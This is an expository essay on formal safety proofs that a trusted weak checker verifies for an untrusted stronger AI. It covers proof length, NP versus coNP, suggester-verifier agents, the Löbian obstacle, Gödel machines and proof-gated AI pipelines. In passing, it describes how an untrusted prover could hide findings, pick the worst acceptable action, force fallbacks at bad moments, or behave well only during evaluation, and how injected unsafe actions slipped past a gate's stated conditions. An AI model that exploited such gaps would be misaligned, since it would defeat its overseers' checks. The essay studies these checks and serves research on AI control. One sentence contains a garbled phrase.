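# The length and cost of safety proofs that a weak checker must verify for a stronger AI

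## What a proof costs to find, to write down and to check

A formal safety proof establishes, by fixed rules of logic, that a program or an action cannot do certain harmful things. In several proposals for controlling advanced AI, a powerful AI that nobody trusts suggests an action and must supply a proof that the action is safe. A much simpler program, which people do trust, checks the proof, and the action goes ahead only if the proof is valid. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, want such checks built into DNA synthesizers, drones and computer chips. A more theoretical design, the suggester-verifier agent, acts only on proofs that a stronger reasoner gives it.

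The stronger party is the prover, and the weaker, trusted party is the checker. The checker does not have to understand the prover or guess its motives, because a proof's validity does not depend on the prover's honesty. But for the arrangement to work, a proof has to exist, the prover has to find it, it has to fit in storage, and the checker has to finish verifying it while the action is still worth taking.

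### A proof in four lines

A formal proof is a list of statements. Each one is either an assumption that the parties accepted beforehand (an axiom) or follows from earlier lines by a rule from a fixed list. Take two rules. Rule A: from "X" and "if X, then Y", write "Y". Rule B: from "X", write "X, or Y". Suppose a laboratory wants a guarantee that either no gas flows or an alarm sounds. Here is a proof:

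1. The valve is shut. (axiom)
2. If the valve is shut, no gas flows. (axiom)
3. No gas flows. (lines 1 and 2, rule A)
4. No gas flows, or the alarm sounds. (line 3, rule B)

The checker needs no knowledge of valves to check this proof, because it only compares strings of symbols. For line 3, it looks up lines 1 and 2, confirms that line 2 has the form "if X, then Y" with line 1 in the place of X, and confirms that line 3 is Y. The proof still passes if the valve is actually open. In that case, the error is in the first axiom, which is part of the world model, the formal description of the environment in which the proof takes place. The sentence on line 4 is the specification, the formal statement of what counts as safe.

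Axioms, rules and the mechanical test together make up a proof system. Complexity theorists use a broader definition from Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow, which *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) restates. Under this definition, a proof system is any deterministic algorithm that takes a claim and a purported proof and accepts or rejects the proof. The algorithm must run fast relative to the length of its input, accept at least one proof of every true claim of the kind in question, and accept no proof of a false one. The record of a long computation can therefore serve as a proof if a program can check it.

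Real checkers are not much more complicated than the clerk. Carneiro (2019), in *Metamath Zero*, describes one whose basic operation is substitution: put given expressions in the place of variables, then compare. Carneiro laid out the proof file so that checking takes time roughly in proportion to its length, and the program went through a library of more than 34,000 proofs in set theory in 195 milliseconds. The standard libraries of better-known systems such as Lean and Isabelle took over an hour to compile, a comparison that Carneiro himself calls unfair. The price per line clearly depends a great deal on the design. (In some systems one short line can also call for a long computation. An honest measure of length then has to count the steps of that computation too.)

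### Four quantities

People often combine four separate things into one number, "the cost of a proof": the work of finding the proof, its length, the work of checking it, and what somebody must still trust after the check succeeds.

*Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) measures all four on the same problem, which is rare. The problem, which is a century old, is to find the largest n for which the whole numbers from 1 to n can be coloured with five colours so that no a, b and c of the same colour satisfy a + b = c. The answer is 160. To prove it, Heule translated the statement "such a colouring exists for 161" into a formula of true-or-false variables. He then used a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make such a formula true, to establish that no values work.

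| Quantity | What Heule reports |
|---|---|
| Finding the proof | Just over 14 CPU years (one CPU year is one processor running for a year) |
| Length | About 2.2 petabytes, compressed |
| Checking | About 36 CPU years: 20.5 to rewrite the proof in a format suited to the checker, 15.6 for the checker itself |
| Left on trust | Among other things, about a dozen lines of C code that translate the puzzle into the formula |

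Checking this proof took longer than finding it, although a solution is usually expected to be easier to verify than to discover. The proof is largely a record of the search, so reading all of it repeats much of the work. An untrusted prover could do the rewriting, which took 20.5 years, because a mistake there would only make the checker reject the result. The checker would still need 15.6 years, slightly more than the original search.

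Checking time is also roughly proportional to proof length in a second case. For a similar puzzle about Pythagorean triples, *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019) reports a proof of over 200 terabytes and a checking time of about 4 CPU years. Heule's proof is about ten times as large in the same file format and took about nine times as long to check. The two projects used different tools, so the match is less exact than it looks.

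Faster computers reduce the time it takes to find and check a proof, but they do not shrink the fourth quantity, the trusted base. Carneiro's list of what a user of Metamath Zero must rely on includes the checker and the file that states the theorem. The user also relies on the screen that displays that file, on the operating system, which must keep other programs from tampering with the check, and on their own understanding of the file. The proof is not on the list, and Carneiro treats it like data from a possibly malicious stranger on the internet. Designers can make the checker very small. *Carnap Ten Years Later* (2026), which describes teaching software built on the same system, sets the target as a program small enough for one person to understand in full. Designers have no equivalent method for the statement of the theorem. Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the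 document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), worries less about bugs in the proof language Lean than about people or machines coding a theorem into it wrongly, so that Lean certifies a different theorem from the one intended.

### Polynomial and exponential growth

If checking time is proportional to proof length, even a checker that takes little time per line is useful only when a short enough proof exists. At a billion lines a second, checking a proof of 2^100 lines (about 1.3 × 10^30) would take 40 trillion years, nearly three thousand times the age of the universe.

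Let n be the size of a problem, such as the number of yes-or-no facts about a laboratory that the prover does not know. A quantity grows polynomially if it is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n^3. It grows exponentially if it multiplies by a fixed factor each time n increases by one, as 2^n does. With 100 unknown facts there are 2^100 possible laboratories, and a proof that handled each laboratory separately would need at least that many lines.

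| n | n^3 lines | Time to check | 2^n lines | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 microsecond | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 125,000 | 0.1 milliseconds | 1.1 × 10^15 | 13 days |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1 millisecond | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware hardly helps in the exponential column, because a checker a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more unknown facts in the same time. An argument that covers many cases at once helps more. The four-line proof above doesn't use the temperature of the room or the colour of the door, so it holds for every combination of them. Whether a short general argument exists depends on the claim and the proof system. A cleverer prover is more likely to find one, but only if it exists.

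Some growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential. The standard test problem is 3-SAT, which is to decide whether true-or-false variables can be set so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition can be met in any of three ways. Until October 2026, most researchers assumed that 3-SAT needs exponential time, which is known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI then refuted it. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm takes time of about 2 to the power n·log log n/√(log n), up to constants in the exponent, which is less than exponential but far more than any polynomial. The record of a run can serve as a proof that a 3-SAT problem has no solution, so the worst-case length of such proofs also fell in theory. But a growth rate describes what happens as n increases without limit, and the new algorithm makes no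 difference in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out that even its best version is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input a computer could hold.

### NP, coNP and "this never causes harm"

Complexity theorists sort questions by how fast the work they require grows with the size of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof, meaning one of polynomial length that a checker can verify in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). A program can check a proposed list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way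 to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

The opposite claim, that no such group exists, is a coNP claim. A coNP claim says that no counterexample exists, and any counterexample would be short evidence that it is false (here, a list of 300 names). It is not obvious what a short proof that the claim is true would look like. Heule's puzzle includes both kinds of claim. The claim that a colouring exists for 160 is an NP claim. A solver finds a colouring in less than a minute, and anyone can check it by going through 6,400 sums. The claim that none exists for 161 is a coNP claim, and its only known proof takes up petabytes.

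"This action never causes harm" has the second form. If it is false, a short counterexample can disprove it by giving one set of circumstances and a simulation that runs from the action to the harm. A proof must cover every set of circumstances that the world model allows. The claim fits coNP exactly only when the circumstances have a short description and the simulation finishes in polynomial time. It is generally harder still if the world model sets no time limit or lets an adversary answer each move.

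Cook and Reckhow proved that coNP claims all have short proofs in some proof system if and only if NP equals coNP. They took tautologies, formulas that are true whatever values their variables take, as the standard coNP claims. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) spells out one direction of the argument. If some proof system had polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies, those proofs would be the short, checkable evidence that membership in NP requires. Every coNP claim translates into a tautology, so all of coNP would lie inside NP. Conversely, if NP equals coNP, then tautologies have short evidence and a program that checks it, and that program is the proof system.

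If instead NP and coNP differ, then every proof system, however strong its axioms, has some family of true claims whose shortest proofs grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the claim. This limit applies to the hardest claims, so a demand for proof can still work well if enough useful actions have short safety proofs, and engineers can choose designs with that in mind. No one knows how to identify the hard claims for the stronger proof systems. *Proof Complexity of Linear Logics* (2026) notes that even for Frege systems, the ordinary textbook style of propositional logic, all known techniques for proving that long proofs are necessary have failed.

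Whether P equals NP and whether NP equals coNP were both still open in early December 2026, although much else in the field had just been settled. In late November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP differs from VNP, the analogue of P differing from NP for circuits that add and multiply. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) raised his confidence that P differs from NP from 95% to 96% on the news. It had been 97% before the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted. On 3 December Fortnow still called P versus NP open, and did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof that NP differs from coNP would also prove that P differs from NP, so nobody had proved that either. On whether NP and coNP had been proved equal, Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026), a status page added on 5 December, listed the topic as open.

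P versus NP also affects how hard proofs are to find. If P equalled NP, Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), there would be an efficient way to find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. If they differ, short proofs can exist that no efficient algorithm reliably finds. Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved this in 2019 for resolution, a simple proof system and the most studied one. They showed that unless P equals NP, no algorithm can reliably find resolution proofs in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one, as Arteche, de Rezende and colleagues recount in *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (2026). This result also concerns the worst case. AI systems now find proofs that Fortnow, by his own account, did not imagine they would find so soon.

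### Three ways to fail

A demand for a safety proof can fail because nobody can state the claim formally. It is fairly easy to write a formal specification for "No one gets into this computer without valid credentials", but hard to write one for "Nobody comes to harm". A prover cannot start until someone has written that specification.

The claim may also have a formal statement but be false in the world model. If the model lets the valve leak, "no gas flows" is false there, and a sound proof system cannot prove it. The real valve may leak too, in which case the refusal was right, or the valve may be fine and the model too cautious. In either case, the prover can usually show a counterexample, and people can then argue about whether it could happen.

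The claim may also be true in the model but have only proofs that are too long to find or to check. In the extreme case, the system contains no proof of it at all. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that this can happen in any consistent system whose axioms are set out by a mechanical rule and are rich enough for arithmetic. The prover then has no counterexample to show. It can report that it searched and found nothing, but a prover that wanted to hide what it found could report the same.

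## An agent that acts only on proofs from a stronger one

The suggester-verifier agent keeps to a safe default, and departs from it only when its stronger adviser, the suggester, proves that the departure does no worse. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, turned this rule into a mathematical model. The model uses five symbols (f(o) is a shortened form of the original notation):

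| Symbol | Meaning | In a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| o | The observation the agent has just made | The sensor readings |
| a | The action the suggester proposes | Run a reaction |
| f(o) | The fallback action, which a fixed default policy chooses after observing o | Leave the equipment off |
| EU(o, a) | Expected utility: a number from 0 to 1 for how good the results of a are on average, given o | An average over everything that might be wrong with the equipment |
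| T | The proof system, for example ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory | The axioms and rules that the checker applies |

The suggester reads o and returns either an error or an action a with a proof, in T, that

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).

The agent checks the proof and takes action a if it is valid. If the proof is invalid or the suggester returned an error, the agent takes the fallback action f(o). The agent therefore does at least as well as its fallback, provided the theorems of T are true and EU scores outcomes correctly. Fallenstein and Soares propose "do nothing" as a fallback because it is at least unlikely to destroy the world.

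This guarantee is weaker than safety. Suppose the fallback scores 0.5, and a proposed action has a 99% chance of an outcome worth 0.9 and a 1% chance of a disaster worth 0. The action's expected utility is 0.891, so it passes. Anyone who wants to rule out the 1% chance of disaster has to build that requirement into the definition of expected utility or require a proof of a different statement. The suggester also chooses among all the actions that pass, so a suggester with bad aims can choose the worst of them.

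### Forty unknowns

Fallenstein and Soares's agent needs only a definition of EU in the language of set theory, which the suggester's proof unfolds as far as the comparison requires. The agent never computes EU(o, a), which would mean averaging over every way the world might turn out, something no realistic agent could do. Similarly, a diner knows that adding a dessert raises the bill without knowing either total.

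For example, suppose a laboratory has 40 pipe joints, any of which may leak. There are 2^40 possible combinations of leaky and tight joints, about 1.1 trillion, and EU is the average score over these combinations. If every joint is tight, running the reaction scores 0.10 more than leaving the equipment off. Each leaky joint lowers the score of running the reaction by at most 0.002, and leaks don't affect the score while the equipment is off.

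A proof by cases goes through the combinations one at a time and shows that the reaction still comes out ahead in each. At one line per case and 100 bytes per line, it fills 110 terabytes, and a checker that reads a billion lines a second needs 18 minutes. The short proof treats the joints separately:

- Lines 1 to 40: joint 1 costs at most 0.002, joint 2 costs at most 0.002, and so on.
- Line 41: all the joints together cost at most 40 × 0.002 = 0.08.
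- Line 42: the reaction is ahead by at least 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02 in every combination, and therefore on average.

The short proof doesn't include the probability of a leak, so nobody could work out either expected utility from it. With 80 joints that each account for a loss of at most 0.001, the short proof grows to 82 lines, while the proof by cases would take 38 million years to check.

The short proof is possible because the losses add up, with each depending on a single joint, and because the reaction's margin is large enough to cover all the worst cases at once. If the reaction gained only 0.07, line 42 would fail, because the worst-case losses total 0.08. The suggester could then use probabilities. The expected total loss is the sum of the expected losses at each joint, even when leaks tend to occur together, so if each joint leaks with a probability of at most 10%, the expected total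 is at most 40 × 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.008. That proof is about as short, but it relies on the world model getting 40 probabilities right.

Unknowns that interact make the proof longer. If each possible harm depends on at most three joints, there are 9,880 groups of three with eight cases each, or about 79,000 lines, which is still easy. If the joints are split between two rooms of 20, and the harm in one room does not depend on the other, the prover can handle each room separately, which takes 2^20 + 2^20 cases, or about 2.1 million. Tegmark and Omohundro apply the same arithmetic to the search for proofs, where splitting a goal in half replaces 2^(2n) candidates with 2^n + 2^n. They expect such splits to be common in software, because good programmers already build large programs from parts and have an argument for each part. But if an explosion depends on all 40 joints in some arbitrary way,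 there may be no way to split the problem, and the prover may have no better method than going through every case.

Engineers therefore have some control over proof length, because they can build walls between rooms and limit how much gas each pipe can hold. These measures make the losses separate in reality, so the world model can treat them as separate. If engineers define EU as a sum without building the walls, the proof is just as short, but what it proves may be false of the laboratory.

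### A new proof for every action

The inequality contains both o and a, so if a sensor reading changes, an earlier proof may no longer apply. The suggester has to find a new proof for each decision, and the agent has to check it while the observation is still current. A real machine has limited time to do this, which Fallenstein and Soares's model leaves out. If the agent must decide within a second and can check a billion lines in that time, a proof by cases can cover at most 29 unknowns, even if the suggester finds the proof instantly.

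Researchers on self-driving cars have built systems that work much like this. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An online verification framework for motion planning of self-driving vehicles*, verify each planned trajectory while the car is driving. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version of the technique in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, which allows other traffic to do anything that the traffic rules permit. In tests on urban scenarios recorded in real traffic, the car executed only safe trajectories, even with a planner that was unaware of other road users. That is good evidence for the basic idea, since a planner that cannot see other cars is about as untrustworthy as a suggester gets without being malicious. (The verifier in these cars does the calculation itself and doesn't read a proof from the planner, so it bears the cost of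 finding as well as checking.)

A moving car cannot safely default to doing nothing. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes a car that starts with a verified emergency trajectory and accepts a new plan only if the plan leaves it with another verified emergency trajectory for the next step. If the search fails or runs out of time, the car stays safe by following the emergency trajectory from the step before. This method compromises driving style somewhat. Gentle emergency braking takes longer to stop the car, so the planner must predict traffic further ahead, and the car is more likely to be overcautious.

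*Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists three options for when a car's planner misses the time limit. The car can use the latest safe candidate from the unfinished calculation, continue with the unused part of the previous plan, or stop along a trajectory that a second controller computes in parallel. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of the field, says that constructing verified backup trajectories in real time is still a primary challenge. It also notes that an emergency manoeuvre can cause a collision when other drivers break the rules.

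A suggester can also force the fallback at any moment by returning no proof, so designers who don't trust the suggester have to assume that the fallback will happen at the worst possible time. This is a serious problem if the fallback is an emergency stop on a motorway, but matters little if it only leaves a laboratory idle.

### One proof for a successor

The agent could avoid needing a separate proof for each decision by handing over control to a successor. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, an action can include rewriting the agent, so the suggester can propose a successor and prove that its decisions will be good enough. That one proof covers every later decision, and the agent can take as long as it likes to check it.

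Such a proof has to be abstract, because an agent that could predict each of its successor's actions would already be as smart as the successor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2015 announcement *New report* calls this the Vingean principle. People do this kind of abstract reasoning informally. Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers decided to run it against Garry Kasparov without knowing which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched for moves and that the search aimed at winning.

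The abstract argument is short when the successor is itself a suggester-verifier agent. The successor takes either its fallback action or an action it has proved to be at least as good. If its fallback is at least as good as the old one, and whatever it proves is true, then the handover is at least as good as the old fallback.

The problem is that this argument assumes whatever the successor proves is true, and the present agent has to prove that assumption in T. If the successor also uses T, then T has to prove "if T proves X, then X" for every relevant statement X. When X is "0 = 1", this is equivalent to "T never proves a contradiction". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove that about itself. More precisely, by Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves X, then X" only when T already proves X. So an agent that reasons in ZFC cannot use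 this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, named this problem the Löbian obstacle.

Simply giving the agent more trust in its successors creates a different problem. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent that wants a button pressed and does not care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button still gets pressed later. So it waits, every later version reasons the same way, and no version ever presses the button.

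Some methods partly avoid this obstacle. An agent can start with a strong system T7 and hand over to a successor that uses a weaker one, T6, but after seven rewrites it reaches plain ZFC and has to stop. Fallenstein also found an endless sequence of systems in which each can prove that the next one's theorems are true, for a limited class of statements. This class includes claims such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world" for every t. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented "if provable, then true" in a working theorem prover, but they needed an extra axiom about very large infinite sets. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch results for agents that reason with probabilities, to which Löb's theorem does not apply. One of these results assumes, without proving it, that the agent's separate decisions fit together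 well, an assumption Demski and colleagues themselves call unjustifiable. An agent could also accept a guarantee that covers only proofs up to a fixed length, or question its successor interactively.

Proving each action separately avoids the obstacle only if EU leaves out the agent's own later decisions. If EU covers the whole future, the value of even opening a valve depends partly on what the agent will do next, so the agent again faces the question of whether it can trust itself.

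### Gödel machines

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an older design, a self-improving program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs. Before making a rewrite, the program must prove that switching to the new code at a certain time gives higher utility than continuing with the old code.

This comparison is demanding because the old code would keep searching. The proof must show that making the rewrite now beats waiting for any better one the search might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal relative to its axioms, which cover its hardware, initial program, environment and utility function. He also offers a relaxed version that replaces "higher" with "at least as high", which is closer to Fallenstein and Soares's inequality. As in their model, the machine does not have to compute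 the utilities. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the moment needed to install the change, without calculating the exact gain.

The theorem includes the time of the switch, which serves as a deadline. A small built-in routine then checks whether enough time remains before it, and if not, the machine does not switch. Schmidhuber accepts that a machine with limited time and memory will miss every improvement whose value it cannot prove within those limits.

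Finding the proofs is the larger problem. Searching through all possible proofs in order of size takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Schmidhuber's machine instead runs programs that write proofs, and gives more time to the shorter ones. He shows that this is only a constant factor slower than the best such program, but with 10 possible instructions and a best program of 30 instructions, that constant is about 10^30.

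Fallenstein and Soares point out that the Löbian obstacle also applies here, in an unusual form. The machine's fallback is to remain a Gödel machine, and it cannot prove that its own proof system is consistent. An inconsistent system could approve any policy, including, by luck, the best one. Because the machine cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that a rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is.

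Later self-improving systems keep the Gödel machine's name but do not require proofs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) calls the proof requirement impractical and tests each new version of a coding agent by experiment. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) notes that papers in this line report gains at the end of a run, which do not show whether any single edit addressed the failure that prompted it. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) test every change and limit the probability of ever accepting one that is not an improvement. Their limit applies to a specified evaluation, so it gives little assurance about a proposer that behaves well during evaluations and differently afterwards.

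### Reusing proofs

To keep proof checking from slowing everything down, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that an operating system could record which proofs it has checked. It would then need to verify each program only the first time the program runs.

A proof about a program usually covers all its permitted inputs, so it stays valid however often the program runs, and the time spent checking it can be spread over every run. If the check takes an hour and the program runs a million times, checking averages 3.6 milliseconds per run. *LARK* (2026) describes a case well suited to this, in which AI agents prove in Lean that a GPU kernel, a small program for a graphics processor, computes the same thing as a reference version. Human experts define the model of the machine and the meaning of each operation in advance, and the same model applies to every kernel.

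Stored proofs help much less with actions that depend on a new situation. Pek and colleagues chose to verify trajectories during the drive because all traffic situations differ, and there would be too many to verify in advance, even after grouping similar ones. If 40 yes-or-no sensor readings in the laboratory could occur in any combination with equal probability, a million stored proofs would cover about one situation in a million. Real situations repeat more often, but a safety check matters most in the rare ones.

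Caching parts of proofs works better. The 40 lines about individual joints stay valid as long as the joints don't change, so the proof for a new decision may need only a new sum. Schmidhuber's machine can keep the programs that produced its earlier proofs and spend half its search time extending the latest program. This can speed up finding and checking proofs, but someone still has to produce and check the new part before the deadline.

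Designers can also prove a whole program safe instead of proving each action separately. For example, they can prove that a valve controller keeps the pressure below a limit for every possible sensor reading, and then store that single proof. This works for controllers simple enough to analyse. For an AI that invents new kinds of action, the proof must show that everything the AI will ever decide is acceptable, which is again the problem of trusting a successor.

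### Proposers and gates

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin 2026), an invited paper at the logic conference LICS, describes the current form of the idea. A proposer, which may be a language model, suggests a change to a running system, which Amin calls the substrate, and supplies evidence for the change. A gate, ideally small and mechanical, checks the evidence against a policy and accepts or rejects the change.

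In her main example the substrate is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and the evidence is a proof in Lean. The policy requires each change to be a conservative extension, which roughly means that it may add behaviour but must not alter existing behaviour. One proposal lets a number act as multiplication, so that the expression (2 3 4) gives 24. The expression (+ 1 2) still gives 3, and the gate accepts the change. Another proposal would double every numerical result. It has no valid proof, so the gate rejects it before it takes effect.

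Each modification needs one proof. The conditions are much easier than for a car or a laboratory because the specification is precise, the world model is the interpreter itself, and a change can wait until its proof is ready. The gate's own policy can also change if another gate one level up approves. Amin lists the theory of such repeated self-reference as an open question.

In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026), a language model proposes operations on a file system, and a small program checked in Lean permits or blocks each one according to stated conditions. In a controlled test, the program blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil injected, short of the 95% target but more than the 28% blocked by a simple list of forbidden patterns. It blocked no harmless actions. The attacks that got through exploited gaps in the stated conditions, and the remedy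 is to extend them. Koomullil recommends the whole framework only where a mistake costs about ten times as much as a check.

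## The pigeonhole principle: an obvious truth with no short proof in a weak system

A gate or verifier can approve an action only if its proof is short enough to check, and whether a short proof exists depends partly on the rules the checker accepts. The standard example is the pigeonhole principle: if n + 1 pigeons go into n holes, at least two share a hole. This is obvious, but under one simple and widely used set of rules, the length of the shortest proof grows exponentially with n.

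### Four pigeons and three holes

Let x12 stand for "pigeon 1 is in hole 2", and so on. Four pigeons and three holes give 12 such variables. A solver proves the principle by assuming the opposite, that the pigeons do fit, and deriving a contradiction. Nordström and de Rezende (2023), in *Lecture 20*, write this assumption as a list of clauses. A clause is a list of alternatives joined by "or", at least one of which must hold. Four clauses put every pigeon in some hole:

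- x11 or x12 or x13
- x21 or x22 or x23
- x31 or x32 or x33
- x41 or x42 or x43

Another 18 clauses stop pigeons from sharing, one for each pair of pigeons and each hole:

| Pigeons | Hole 1 | Hole 2 | Hole 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | not x11 or not x21 | not x12 or not x22 | not x13 or not x23 |
| 1 and 3 | not x11 or not x31 | not x12 or not x32 | not x13 or not x33 |
| 1 and 4 | not x11 or not x41 | not x12 or not x42 | not x13 or not x43 |
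| 2 and 3 | not x21 or not x31 | not x22 or not x32 | not x23 or not x33 |
| 2 and 4 | not x21 or not x41 | not x22 or not x42 | not x23 or not x43 |
| 3 and 4 | not x31 or not x41 | not x32 or not x42 | not x33 or not x43 |

No choice of true and false for the 12 variables satisfies all 22 clauses. Even with 101 pigeons and 100 holes, the formula has only 10,100 variables and 505,101 clauses, which any laptop can store.

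### Resolution

Resolution is a proof system with a single rule, which derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x", where A and B are any lists of alternatives. The rule is sound because B must hold if x is true, and A must hold if x is false. The proof is finished when it reaches the empty clause, which has no alternatives and so cannot be true.

Resolution refutes the case of two pigeons and one hole in two steps. The clauses are "x11", "x21" and "not x11 or not x21". Resolving the first with the third gives "not x21", and resolving that with "x21" gives the empty clause. With four pigeons and three holes, a possible first step is to resolve "x11 or x12 or x13" with "not x11 or not x21". This gives "not x21 or x12 or x13", which means that if pigeon 2 is in hole 1, pigeon 1 must be in hole 2 or 3.

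Most modern SAT solvers rely on resolution. They try out values for the variables, and whenever they reach a contradiction, they use resolution to derive a new clause that rules out the combination of values that caused it. This technique is called conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). If a formula has no short resolution proof, a solver that only learns clauses in this way cannot refute it quickly, however well it chooses which values to try.

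Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that no polynomial bounds the length of resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle. The usual modern statement is the stronger one that, for some constant δ > 0 and all large enough n, every resolution proof has at least 2^(δn) steps. Cook and Pitassi (1990), in *A Feasibly Constructive Lower Bound for Resolution Proofs*, credit this exponential version to later authors, but many other accounts credit Haken. Buss and Turán (1988), in *Resolution Proofs of Generalized Pigeonhole Principles*, showed that the length is still exponential with, for example, twice as many pigeons as holes.

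### Why every resolution proof is long

It is not obvious how to prove that the pigeonhole principle has no short proof in a weak system, since there are infinitely many possible proofs to rule out. Nordström and de Rezende present Pavel Pudlák's argument, which is simpler than Haken's, as a court case.

A defendant claims to have fitted n + 1 pigeons into n holes, with no two sharing a hole. The prosecutor can only ask questions such as "Is pigeon 5 in hole 2?" and must get the defendant to contradict the claim openly, by putting two pigeons in one hole or leaving a pigeon in no hole. The prosecutor is forgetful and follows an instruction book with one page for each set of notes they might be holding. Each page gives either the next question or some notes to erase. Erasing notes makes the book shorter because different lines of questioning can lead to the same page.

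Any resolution proof can be turned into such a book. The prosecutor starts at the empty clause and works backwards. If the last step combined "x" with "not x", the prosecutor asks whether x is true. The answer makes one of those two clauses false. The prosecutor moves to the false clause, erases any notes that aren't needed to make it false, and repeats this with the step that produced it. This ends at a false original clause, which is an open contradiction. The book needs at most about two pages for each line of the proof, so if every book that always wins is long, every proof is long too.

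The defendant therefore needs a way of answering that forces the book to be long. Saying "no" whenever possible is not enough, because the prosecutor can ask whether pigeon 1 is in each hole except the last, then ask the same about pigeon 2, which leaves both pigeons in the last hole. A book for this line of questioning needs only a number of pages proportional to n.

A better defendant secretly puts n/4 random pigeons in n/4 random holes before the trial, and answers questions about those pigeons accordingly. For any other pigeon, the defendant says "no" until the prosecutor's notes rule out n/2 holes for it, and then reserves a free hole for that pigeon. If the prosecutor erases the notes, the defendant cancels the reservation.

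This defendant gets stuck only when a pigeon has n/2 holes ruled out and other pigeons have taken all the rest. At least n/2 pigeons then have holes. Only n/4 of them got their holes before the trial, so at least n/4 got theirs during it. For each of these, the prosecutor's notes must contain either a "yes" or n/2 "no" answers.

For any page with that much information about n/4 pigeons, the defendant placed roughly a quarter of those pigeons, or n/16, before the trial. The page allows each of them at most n/2 holes, and at least 3n/4 holes were free when the defendant placed that pigeon, so the chance that it went into an allowed hole is at most two thirds. The chance that the page fits the defendant's whole secret arrangement is therefore roughly (2/3)^(n/16) or less. Every trial must pass through some page of this kind, whatever the arrangement, so the book needs at least about 1.5^(n/16)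 such pages.

For 100 holes, this rough count gives a minimum proof length of only 13 pages. The minimum rises to about 4 × 10^17 pages for 1,600 holes and more than 10^35 for 3,200. The theorem describes how proof length grows, and it gives little information about small cases. Still, Grosof, Zhang and Heule (2022) report in *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle* that most solvers take exponential time on this problem.

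Resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle are long because clauses cannot state counts concisely. A clause can record facts about particular pigeons and holes, but no short clause expresses "these five pigeons fill five holes between them", so the proof has to work through the different ways they could do so.

### Short proofs in stronger systems

Stephen Cook wrote a short proof of the pigeonhole principle using resolution with one additional rule, the extension rule. This rule lets a proof introduce a new variable as an abbreviation for a combination of old ones, as long as the new variable has not appeared before. Resolution with this rule is called extended resolution.

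Cook shrinks the problem one pigeon at a time. Suppose n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes. Cook removes the last pigeon and closes the last hole. If another pigeon was in the last hole, it moves to the hole that the last pigeon left. Now n pigeons fit into n − 1 holes. Repeating this eventually leaves two pigeons in one hole, which gives a contradiction in two steps.

With four pigeons and three holes, the first round defines six new variables. For each pigeon i from 1 to 3 and each hole j from 1 to 2,

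yij means: xij, or (xi3 and x4j).

In words, pigeon i is in hole j after the move if it was there before, or if it was in hole 3 and pigeon 4 was in hole j. The second round defines two more variables from these six in the same way. No step of the proof requires knowing the overall arrangement of pigeons in holes.

The length of Cook's proof grows as n^4. Grosof and colleagues reduced this to n^3 in DRAT, the standard format for the proofs that solvers produce. The number of clauses in the formula also grows as n^3, so their proof is longer than the formula by only a constant factor.

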